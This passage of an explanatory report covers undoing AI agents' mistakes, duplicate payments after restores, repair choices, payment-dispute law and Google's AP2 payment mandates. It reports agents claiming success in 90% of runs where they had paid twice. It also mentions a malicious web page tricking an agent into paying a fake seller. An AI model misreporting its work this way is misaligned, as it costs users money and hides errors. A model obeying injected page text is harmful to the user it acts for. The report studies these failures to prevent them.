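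- Restoring the file only if nobody had changed it since protected the later work in all eight cases, but left the agent's mistake in place.
- A three-way merge, which uses the saved original to separate the agent's edit from later ones, removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the second person had changed another paragraph. When both had changed the same line, it stopped and left the decision to a person.

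Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems in Git, a program that records successive versions of a project. A user can undo a commit (one recorded set of changes) with a "soft reset", which moves the project's history back a step without changing the files. This worked for an ordinary commit, but when the commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset did not restore the markers that show a merge is in progress. Git would then record the user's next commit as an ordinary one, and the history would not show that the two lines had been merged. The registry had classed this tool as fully restorable based on its documented undo.

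In another trial, a colleague committed a change after the agent did. Going back one step removed the colleague's commit from the history and kept the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on disk.

In the clearest example, an agent created a database table, someone added a row to it, and the undo command deleted the table along with the row. The database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compared the two states would have reported a perfect recovery.

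An undo therefore has to remove the agent's change and keep everything people did afterwards. The table shows these two results separately for the cases with later work.

| Later work | Method of undoing | Agent's change removed | Later work kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to another paragraph | Restore the whole file | Yes | No |
| Edit to another paragraph | Three-way merge | Yes | Yes |
| Edit to the same line | Three-way merge | No, left to a person | Yes |
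| Colleague's commit in Git | Go back one commit | No | No |
| New row in the agent's table | Delete the table | Yes | No |
| Edit to another database row | Conditional update | Yes | Yes |
| Edit to the same database row | Conditional update | No, left to a person | Yes |

The conditional update in the last two rows writes the old value back only if the current value is still the one the agent set. This rule would suit app settings well. Suppose the agent changed the default card from a debit card to a credit card. If the credit card is still selected, the agent can safely switch back to the debit card. If the user has since chosen a third card, switching back would override the user's decision, so the agent should ask first.

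These tests were small and deliberately chosen, with two or four files or databases per case, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. They also didn't cover edits made during recovery, so a person who edits a shared shopping list while the agent is restoring it could still lose work.

#### Drafts in a closed tab

An agent can lose someone's work by closing a tab that contains an unfinished draft. Whether the draft comes back depends on the browser and the page, as described earlier, and on how the user tries to recover it. The table shows Waghmare and Sufi's results for text in a plain text box.

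| Attempt at recovery | Page saved nothing | Page saved only the first edit | Page saved every change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen the closed tab in Chromium or Firefox | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Reopen the closed tab in Safari | Nothing | First edit | Full draft |
| Open the page's address again in any of the three | Nothing | First edit | Full draft |
| Restart Chromium or Firefox and open the page | Nothing | First edit | Full draft |

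An agent that has closed the wrong tab should therefore use the browser's command for reopening it before the browser restarts. If it visits the page again instead, it may find an empty box and conclude that the draft is lost. The researchers operated Safari by hand and automated the other two browsers, so the browsers themselves may not explain the whole difference in results. An agent that copied the text before closing the tab would not need any of these methods.

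### Restoring the agent but not the world

Many agent programs regularly save the agent's own memory so that it can continue after a crash. Suppose an agent pays $38 for tickets, then the program crashes and restarts from a checkpoint saved just before the payment. The agent has no memory of paying, so it pays again.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) reproduced this kind of failure with a coding agent and simulated services. The agent repeated the action after all ten restores, but in none of ten runs without a restore. Services such as banks often guard against repeats by ignoring a second request with the same reference number. This works for ordinary programs, which resend the same request, but a language model writes the request again and may invent a new number, in which case the bank treats it as a new payment.

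Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible effects outside the agent, where a restore can't erase it. When a restored agent proposes an action, another model compares it with the log. If the agent has already done the same thing, it receives the recorded response instead of repeating the action. If the action differs in substance, such as by sending money to a different person, the system stops it and shows the earlier entry. The agent can go ahead only by explicitly starting a new branch of the task.

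They had not yet built this system and acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes. If the user had asked for two identical orders, for instance, the model would have to work out whether the agent was repeating the first or placing the second. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews this and similar proposals and concludes that none removes the need to reconcile the agent's state with effects that have already reached an outside service.

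#### When nobody knows whether the payment went through

A log is of limited use if the connection fails before the agent learns the result. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this problem in 25,930 runs with nine recent models and simulated services. When a request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the strongest models almost always checked before trying again, and they repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, they found nothing when they checked, and they repeated the action in 56% of runs. Checking the order history after an unclear payment, as the previous section recommends, is therefore not always enough.

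Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this problem by itself. Consider two situations that both begin with a request that gets no reply. In one, the request has vanished. In the other, it will arrive after a delay δ. Suppose the agent always completes the task within a time T when the request has vanished, which means that it sends a second request by then. Let λ be the time a completed order takes to appear in the history. If

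δ > T + λ

then both situations look the same to the agent until after it has sent the second request. It will therefore send one in both, and in the second situation the user pays twice. Waiting longer helps only if the agent knows the maximum delay.

The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out at most one action per label, however many copies of the request arrive. When Li let every service accept such keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had either left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying.

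A changed key also causes problems after a restore, so the harness or the app should store the key where a restore can't affect it. A GUI agent can't attach a key to a tap, so the cinema's app would have to create one when the summary page opens and reuse it for every tap on "Pay".

Users can't rely on the agent to tell them about a duplicate and might find out only from their bank statement. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

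### Choosing a repair

If an exact undo isn't possible, there may be several ways to repair the damage. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that posts a link to confidential employee data in a public Slack channel. The agent could just delete the message. It could also check who has access to the file, share it in the right channel and tell the people affected. In both cases, colleagues who had already read the data would still know what it said.

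The researchers first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare pairs of plans and explain their choices, to find out what people value in a repair. They derived eight qualities from the answers: comprehensiveness, focus on the core problem, likelihood of success, speed, long-term resolution, avoidance of new harm, communication, and respect for the user's choices. A larger group then rated 1,130 pairs of plans on these qualities and chose the plan in each pair that they would want the agent to carry out.

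Only three qualities had a statistically significant effect on which plan people chose. In the model, one more point on a quality's five-point scale multiplies the odds that people choose a plan by e^β, where β is that quality's coefficient in the table.

| Quality | β | Change in odds per point |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.258 | × 1.29 |
| Focus | 0.249 | × 1.28 |
| Comprehensiveness | −0.319 | × 0.73 |

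People tended to prefer a quick, targeted repair to one that dealt with every aspect of the problem. Li and colleagues suggest that thorough plans may have seemed complicated or slow. A plan's likelihood of success had no measurable effect on preference, which is hard to believe when people want a problem fixed. The ratings may overlap too much for the model to separate their effects.

Participants also often disagreed with each other. Two participants rated each of 130 pairs, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute this to real differences in values, though careless ratings could have the same effect. Preferences also varied with the situation. For example, participants gave more weight to respect for the user's choices in mental health support and to speed in traffic routing.

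The researchers used the judgments to train a small model that scores repair plans. After something goes wrong, a language model writes ten plans, the small model picks the one people would probably prefer, and the agent carries it out. They tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a simulated computer, each of which starts after the harm has happened. People watched videos of two repairs at a time and chose the better one. The agent with the trained model scored 120 points higher than the agent alone on a scale like the one used to rate chess players, which means people would prefer its repair about 67% of the time. When a general model chose the plan using the list of eight qualities instead, the figure was 61%.

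These scores compare repairs with each other, so they don't show how often a repair removed the harm. The method also assumes that something has already detected the harm, and the participants judged other people's problems.

Because people disagree about repairs, an agent should be careful about choosing one for the user. If it has accidentally turned on location sharing, it can turn the setting off at once, since that stops further harm and the user can easily turn it on again. If it has bought film tickets for the wrong night, it should ask the user, who may want to exchange them, cancel them or go that night after all.

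## Getting money back after an agent's purchase

If the user cancels the tickets for the wrong night, any refund of the $38 has to come from the cinema or a bank. The amount depends on how far the payment has been processed, on the cinema's terms and, if the cinema refuses, on whether the law treats the purchase as the user's own.

### The stages of a card payment

When the agent taps "Pay", the cinema asks the bank that issued the card (the issuer) to approve the charge. If the issuer agrees, it reserves $38 for the cinema (authorization). The cinema then claims the reserved money (capture), and the banks transfer it (settlement). A refund is a separate payment from the cinema back to the cardholder. In a chargeback, the issuer takes the money back from the cinema's bank under the rules of a card network such as Visa or Mastercard.

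| Stage | Who can stop or return the money | Usual time | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The issuer can decline it, and the cinema can cancel it later | Seconds to decline, until capture to cancel | Use of the $38 until the issuer releases it |
| Capture | The cinema, if it cancels before sending the claim | Often none, because many online sellers capture at once | As above |
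| Settlement | Nobody can stop it, but the cinema can send a refund | A few business days | Depends on the refund |
| Refund | The cinema | Until the deadline in its terms, plus some days for the money to arrive | Any fee |
| Chargeback | The issuer, at the user's request, though the cinema can contest it | Often up to about 120 days, depending on the network and the reason | Time, and possibly the user's account with the cinema |

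Cancelling before capture comes closest to an undo because no money has moved yet. A refund is a compensating transaction in Gray's sense.

A chargeback requires a reason, and the reason depends on who made the mistake:

- If the cinema charged the card twice for one order, the user has a good case for getting the second payment back.
- If the app displayed today's showing but issued tickets for tomorrow, the cinema didn't deliver what it sold, so the user again has a good case.
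- If the agent chose tomorrow's showing, the cinema delivered exactly what the order specified. The user can then only argue that the payment was unauthorized.

The receipt looks the same in the last two cases. A screenshot of the summary page, saved just before the tap on "Pay", could distinguish them.

### Other ways to pay

Some payments are harder to recover than card payments because no network stands between buyer and seller with the power to reverse them.

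| Payment | Who can return the money | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Instant bank transfer | Normally the recipient | The money arrives within seconds, and the sender's bank can usually only ask for it back |
| App-store purchase | The store, under its own refund policy | The developer may have no control over the refund |
| Cryptocurrency | The recipient | Once the network has confirmed a transfer, no bank or card network can reverse it |

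Getting a refund through an app store may be easier than getting one from an unknown seller, since one company handles requests for many apps. But apps normally sell cinema tickets outside the store's payment system, which is meant mainly for digital goods, so the user has to ask the cinema for a refund. If the agent can choose how to pay, a card is usually the safest option.

### The wrong showing for $38

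Suppose it is 3 pm, the user wants to see the film tonight, and the agent buys tickets for 7 pm tomorrow. The cinema accepts cancellations or exchanges until two hours before the film, so the user has until 5 pm tomorrow. The table compares three possible sets of terms.

| When the user notices | Refund for a $3 fee | Exchange only | No refunds or exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pm today | $35 back, and tonight's showing may still have seats | Seats for tonight, if any are left | Nothing back |
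| 9 pm today | $35 back, but the user has missed tonight's showing | Seats for another showing | Nothing back |
| 6 pm tomorrow | Nothing back | No exchange | Nothing back |

In every row, the user could also keep the tickets and go tomorrow. If they cancel at 4 pm and buy two tickets for tonight at the same price, they spend $41 in total, including the fee. That exceeds the original $40 limit, so the agent should ask before it rebooks. The opposite mistake, buying tickets for tonight when the user wanted tomorrow's showing, would be more urgent because the refund deadline would be 5 pm today, two hours after the purchase.

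If p is the price, f the refund fee and q the probability that the user notices in time, the expected loss from a wrong purchase is

qf + (1 − q)p

This assumes the tickets are worthless to the user after the deadline. With a price of $38, a fee of $3 and a 90% chance of noticing in time, the expected loss is $6.50. Removing the fee would reduce it to $3.80, while raising the chance of noticing to 99% would reduce it to $3.35. Checking the receipt promptly can therefore save more than slightly better refund terms.

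### Whether the user authorized the mistake

If the cinema refuses a refund, the user can ask the bank to reverse the payment. Consumer law gives strong protection against unauthorized payments, but a payment an agent makes by mistake may not count as unauthorized.

#### Debit cards in the United States

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from US bank accounts, including debit card payments. For a transfer to count as unauthorized, someone other than the consumer must have initiated it "without actual authority", and the consumer must have received no benefit from it, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make them. An access device can be a card, a code or another means of access to the account,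 according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives a family member or co-worker access is "fully liable" for transfers that exceed the authority given, until the consumer notifies the bank. By this reasoning, a user who lets an agent buy tickets for tonight must also pay if it buys tickets for tomorrow. Notifying the bank after reading the receipt protects the user only from liability for later purchases.

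The comparison is imperfect because software is not obviously a "person". But rejecting it may not help the consumer. If the agent is only a tool, like a web browser, then the consumer arguably initiated the transfer, and the definition covers only transfers initiated by someone else.

The user has a better argument if a criminal was involved. The same CFPB interpretation treats a transfer as unauthorized if the person who initiated it obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. If a malicious web page tricks the agent into paying a fake cinema, the user could argue that this was fraud. The bank might reply that the criminal never had the card and only misled the agent that had it.

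#### Credit cards in the United States

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, defines unauthorized use as use by someone who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder receives no benefit (*§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The cardholder owes at most $50 for such use, according to a federal appeals court decision published by FindLaw.

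Apparent authority is roughly the authority an outsider could reasonably infer from the cardholder's conduct. A user who stores a card in the cinema's app and lets an agent operate the app has arguably given the agent at least apparent authority. The cinema might add that the user benefited by receiving two valid tickets.

Credit cards offer a second route. Under Regulation Z, a cardholder can report a billing error, such as a charge for something the seller didn't deliver as agreed, within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. This would help if the cinema had issued the wrong tickets, but not if the agent had ordered the wrong ones. Cardholders may also be able to refuse payment over a dispute with the seller, but generally only for purchases of more than $50, so the cinema tickets are too cheap to qualify.

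#### The European Union

The EU's second Payment Services Directive also treats a payment as authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank (Article 64). Article 73 requires the bank to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day after it learns of the payment, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. The customer must report the payment without undue delay, and normally within 13 months. They may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card, or all of it if they were grossly negligent.

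Under Article 72 of the directive, a record that someone used the card does not necessarily prove that the customer authorized the payment. This gives EU customers more room to dispute a payment than the CFPB's rule about helpers does. The directive has no equally explicit rule for a helper who exceeds instructions, so whether the payment counts as authorized probably depends on national law and the bank's terms.

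A customer can consent to a payment without noticing that it is for the wrong tickets. European rules often require the payer to confirm an online payment with strong authentication, such as a fingerprint in the banking app, and they link that confirmation to the amount and the recipient. The confirmation need not mention the date of the film, so a user who confirms "$38 to the cinema" has consented to the payment even if the tickets are for the wrong date.

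EU consumers can cancel many online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The Consumer Rights Directive exempts leisure services booked for a specific date, such as cinema tickets. A user could therefore normally return a shirt that an agent bought by mistake, but not cinema tickets.

### Who should pay

Several American banks revised their terms in late 2026 to make customers responsible for their agents. Wells Fargo did so in November, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Under Citibank's terms, everything an agent does with access to an account counts as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent, according to 송's *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026).

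Consumers cannot sign away their rights under the US law behind Regulation E, so if a court decided that a payment by a hacked agent was unauthorized, Citibank's terms would not override that decision. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that in December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting such losses to customers.

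The main argument for the banks is that the customer chose the agent and gave it access. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares this to handing someone a credit card. From the bank's point of view, the customer authorized the purchase even if the agent bought the wrong thing. The bank also can't see what the customer told the agent. If it had to refund every alleged mistake, customers who merely regretted a purchase could get their money back by blaming the agent.

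The main argument against making the customer bear the loss is that only the developer can correct the software. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). An agent also differs from a human helper in who can repay the money. Someone who lends a card to a co-worker can ask the co-worker to repay a mistaken purchase, but an agent has no money and its provider may disclaim responsibility, as Google does for its phone agent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, describes the result as a system in which nobody has to repay the user.

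The case for making the agent's provider pay is strongest when the agent ignores a clear instruction, such as "do not buy". It is weaker for the cinema tickets, because the user never gave a date. Under current US rules, the user should expect to bear the loss from this kind of mistake unless the cinema, the card issuer or the agent's provider offers more than the law requires. Kiplinger reports that American Express is the only credit card issuer that covers incorrect purchases by AI agents. It also relays advice to give an agent a separate account with a limited balance.

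Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase are limiting agents' access to customer accounts. These limits would not stop the cinema purchase, because the agent uses a card stored in the cinema's app and never logs in to the bank. The bank may see only an ordinary card payment.

### What Google's payment protocol records

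Even if the law made providers pay for purchases that exceed the user's instructions, someone would have to prove what the instructions were. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The provider has a record of the instruction, the shop has the order and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction.

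The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in September 2025, is meant to make this connection. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, is based on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the seller. A Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it. A mandate is "open" while it contains only limits and "closed" once it applies to a particular order.

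If the user won't be present for the purchase, the protocol works in roughly these steps:

1. The agent turns the user's request into open mandates.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code instead of a language model, shows these limits to the user and obtains a signature.
3. The agent puts together an order, and the seller signs a description of it.
4. The agent closes the mandates by signing them for that order.
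5. The seller checks the order against the limits, and the payment companies check the payment.
6. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If the user is present, they approve the exact order in place of steps 1, 2 and 4.

Both closed mandates contain the same fingerprint of the order, h = H(C), where C is the description signed by the seller and H is a function that gives a practically unique result for each input. If someone later changed the date or price in C, its fingerprint would no longer match the one in the mandates.

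For the cinema purchase, the limits and the final order might look like this:

| | Limit signed by the user | Order signed by the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | This cinema | This cinema |
| Items | Two adult tickets for *M*, today, 7 pm | Two adult tickets for *M*, tomorrow, 7 pm |
| Total | At most $40 | $38 |
| Card | Stored card | Stored card |

The cinema's system should reject this order because the items don't match. However, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the item check by product identifiers, so the check works here only if each showing has its own identifier. If the cinema used one identifier for every adult ticket, the order would pass.

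The check also depends on how the agent translated the request. If the agent wrote "tomorrow" into the open mandate and the user signed without noticing, an order for tomorrow would match the mandate even if the user had originally asked for a different day. The specification leaves this translation to the agent's developer.

#### Evidence, not a refund

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can show what the user allowed, what the cinema offered and what the payment companies approved. If the user signed for today and the cinema accepted an order for tomorrow, the user has strong evidence that the cinema should have refused it. But if the user signed for tomorrow, the cinema can use the same records to prove it.

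AP2 gives the user no right to a refund. The specification does not cover dispute handling, including how long companies must keep the records. According to the documentation, a card network would compare the signed mandate with the complaint. AP2 also supports cryptocurrency, but a user who paid that way could have equally good evidence and no card network to reverse the payment.

AP2 can still prevent some losses because its checks happen before payment. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably stop malicious text from misleading an agent, so they rely on the signed limits to cap the damage. The record could also settle disputes over refund terms. In one example in the documentation, the seller's signed order includes the return policy.

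#### Agents that tap through an ordinary app

An agent that taps through the cinema's ordinary app doesn't produce these records. AP2 requires the seller to sign the order and check the mandate, and the app, built for human customers, does neither. If a seller doesn't support mandates, the protocol lets the agent use an ordinary checkout instead. The documentation distinguishes purchases through Google's newer shopping protocol, which AP2 can extend, from Google's "agentic checkout", which buys directly on a store's website.

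The user in the cinema example therefore has only the instruction, the harness's log, any screenshots and the receipt. The agent's provider could sign its log to show that nobody had changed it afterwards. The signature would prove what the provider recorded, but unless the cinema signed too, the log would be weaker evidence of what the cinema offered.

A bill in the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require certain agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the government's standards institute to identify or develop ways to verify what users have authorized. The user with the unwanted shirt needs evidence that connects different companies' records, but according to Fortune, the bill would not expressly require such evidence.

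### What a refund does not restore

A full refund returns the $38, but it compensates for the purchase rather than reversing it. While the agent held seats for tomorrow, other customers may have bought the last good seats for tonight. The user has also spent time finding the mistake and requesting the refund. If the refund takes several days, they may have to pay for the new tickets before it arrives.

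A refund also doesn't erase the information shared during the purchase. The cinema still has the user's email address and knows which film they wanted to see, and it may keep records of the cancelled order. If the agent accepted data sharing before reaching the seat map, the user has to withdraw that consent separately, because cancelling the tickets doesn't withdraw it.

If the user files a chargeback, the cinema may cancel the tickets, contest the claim or close the user's account, erasing any loyalty points. For a $38 purchase, it usually makes sense to ask the cinema for an exchange first and reserve a chargeback for a duplicate charge or tickets that don't match the order.
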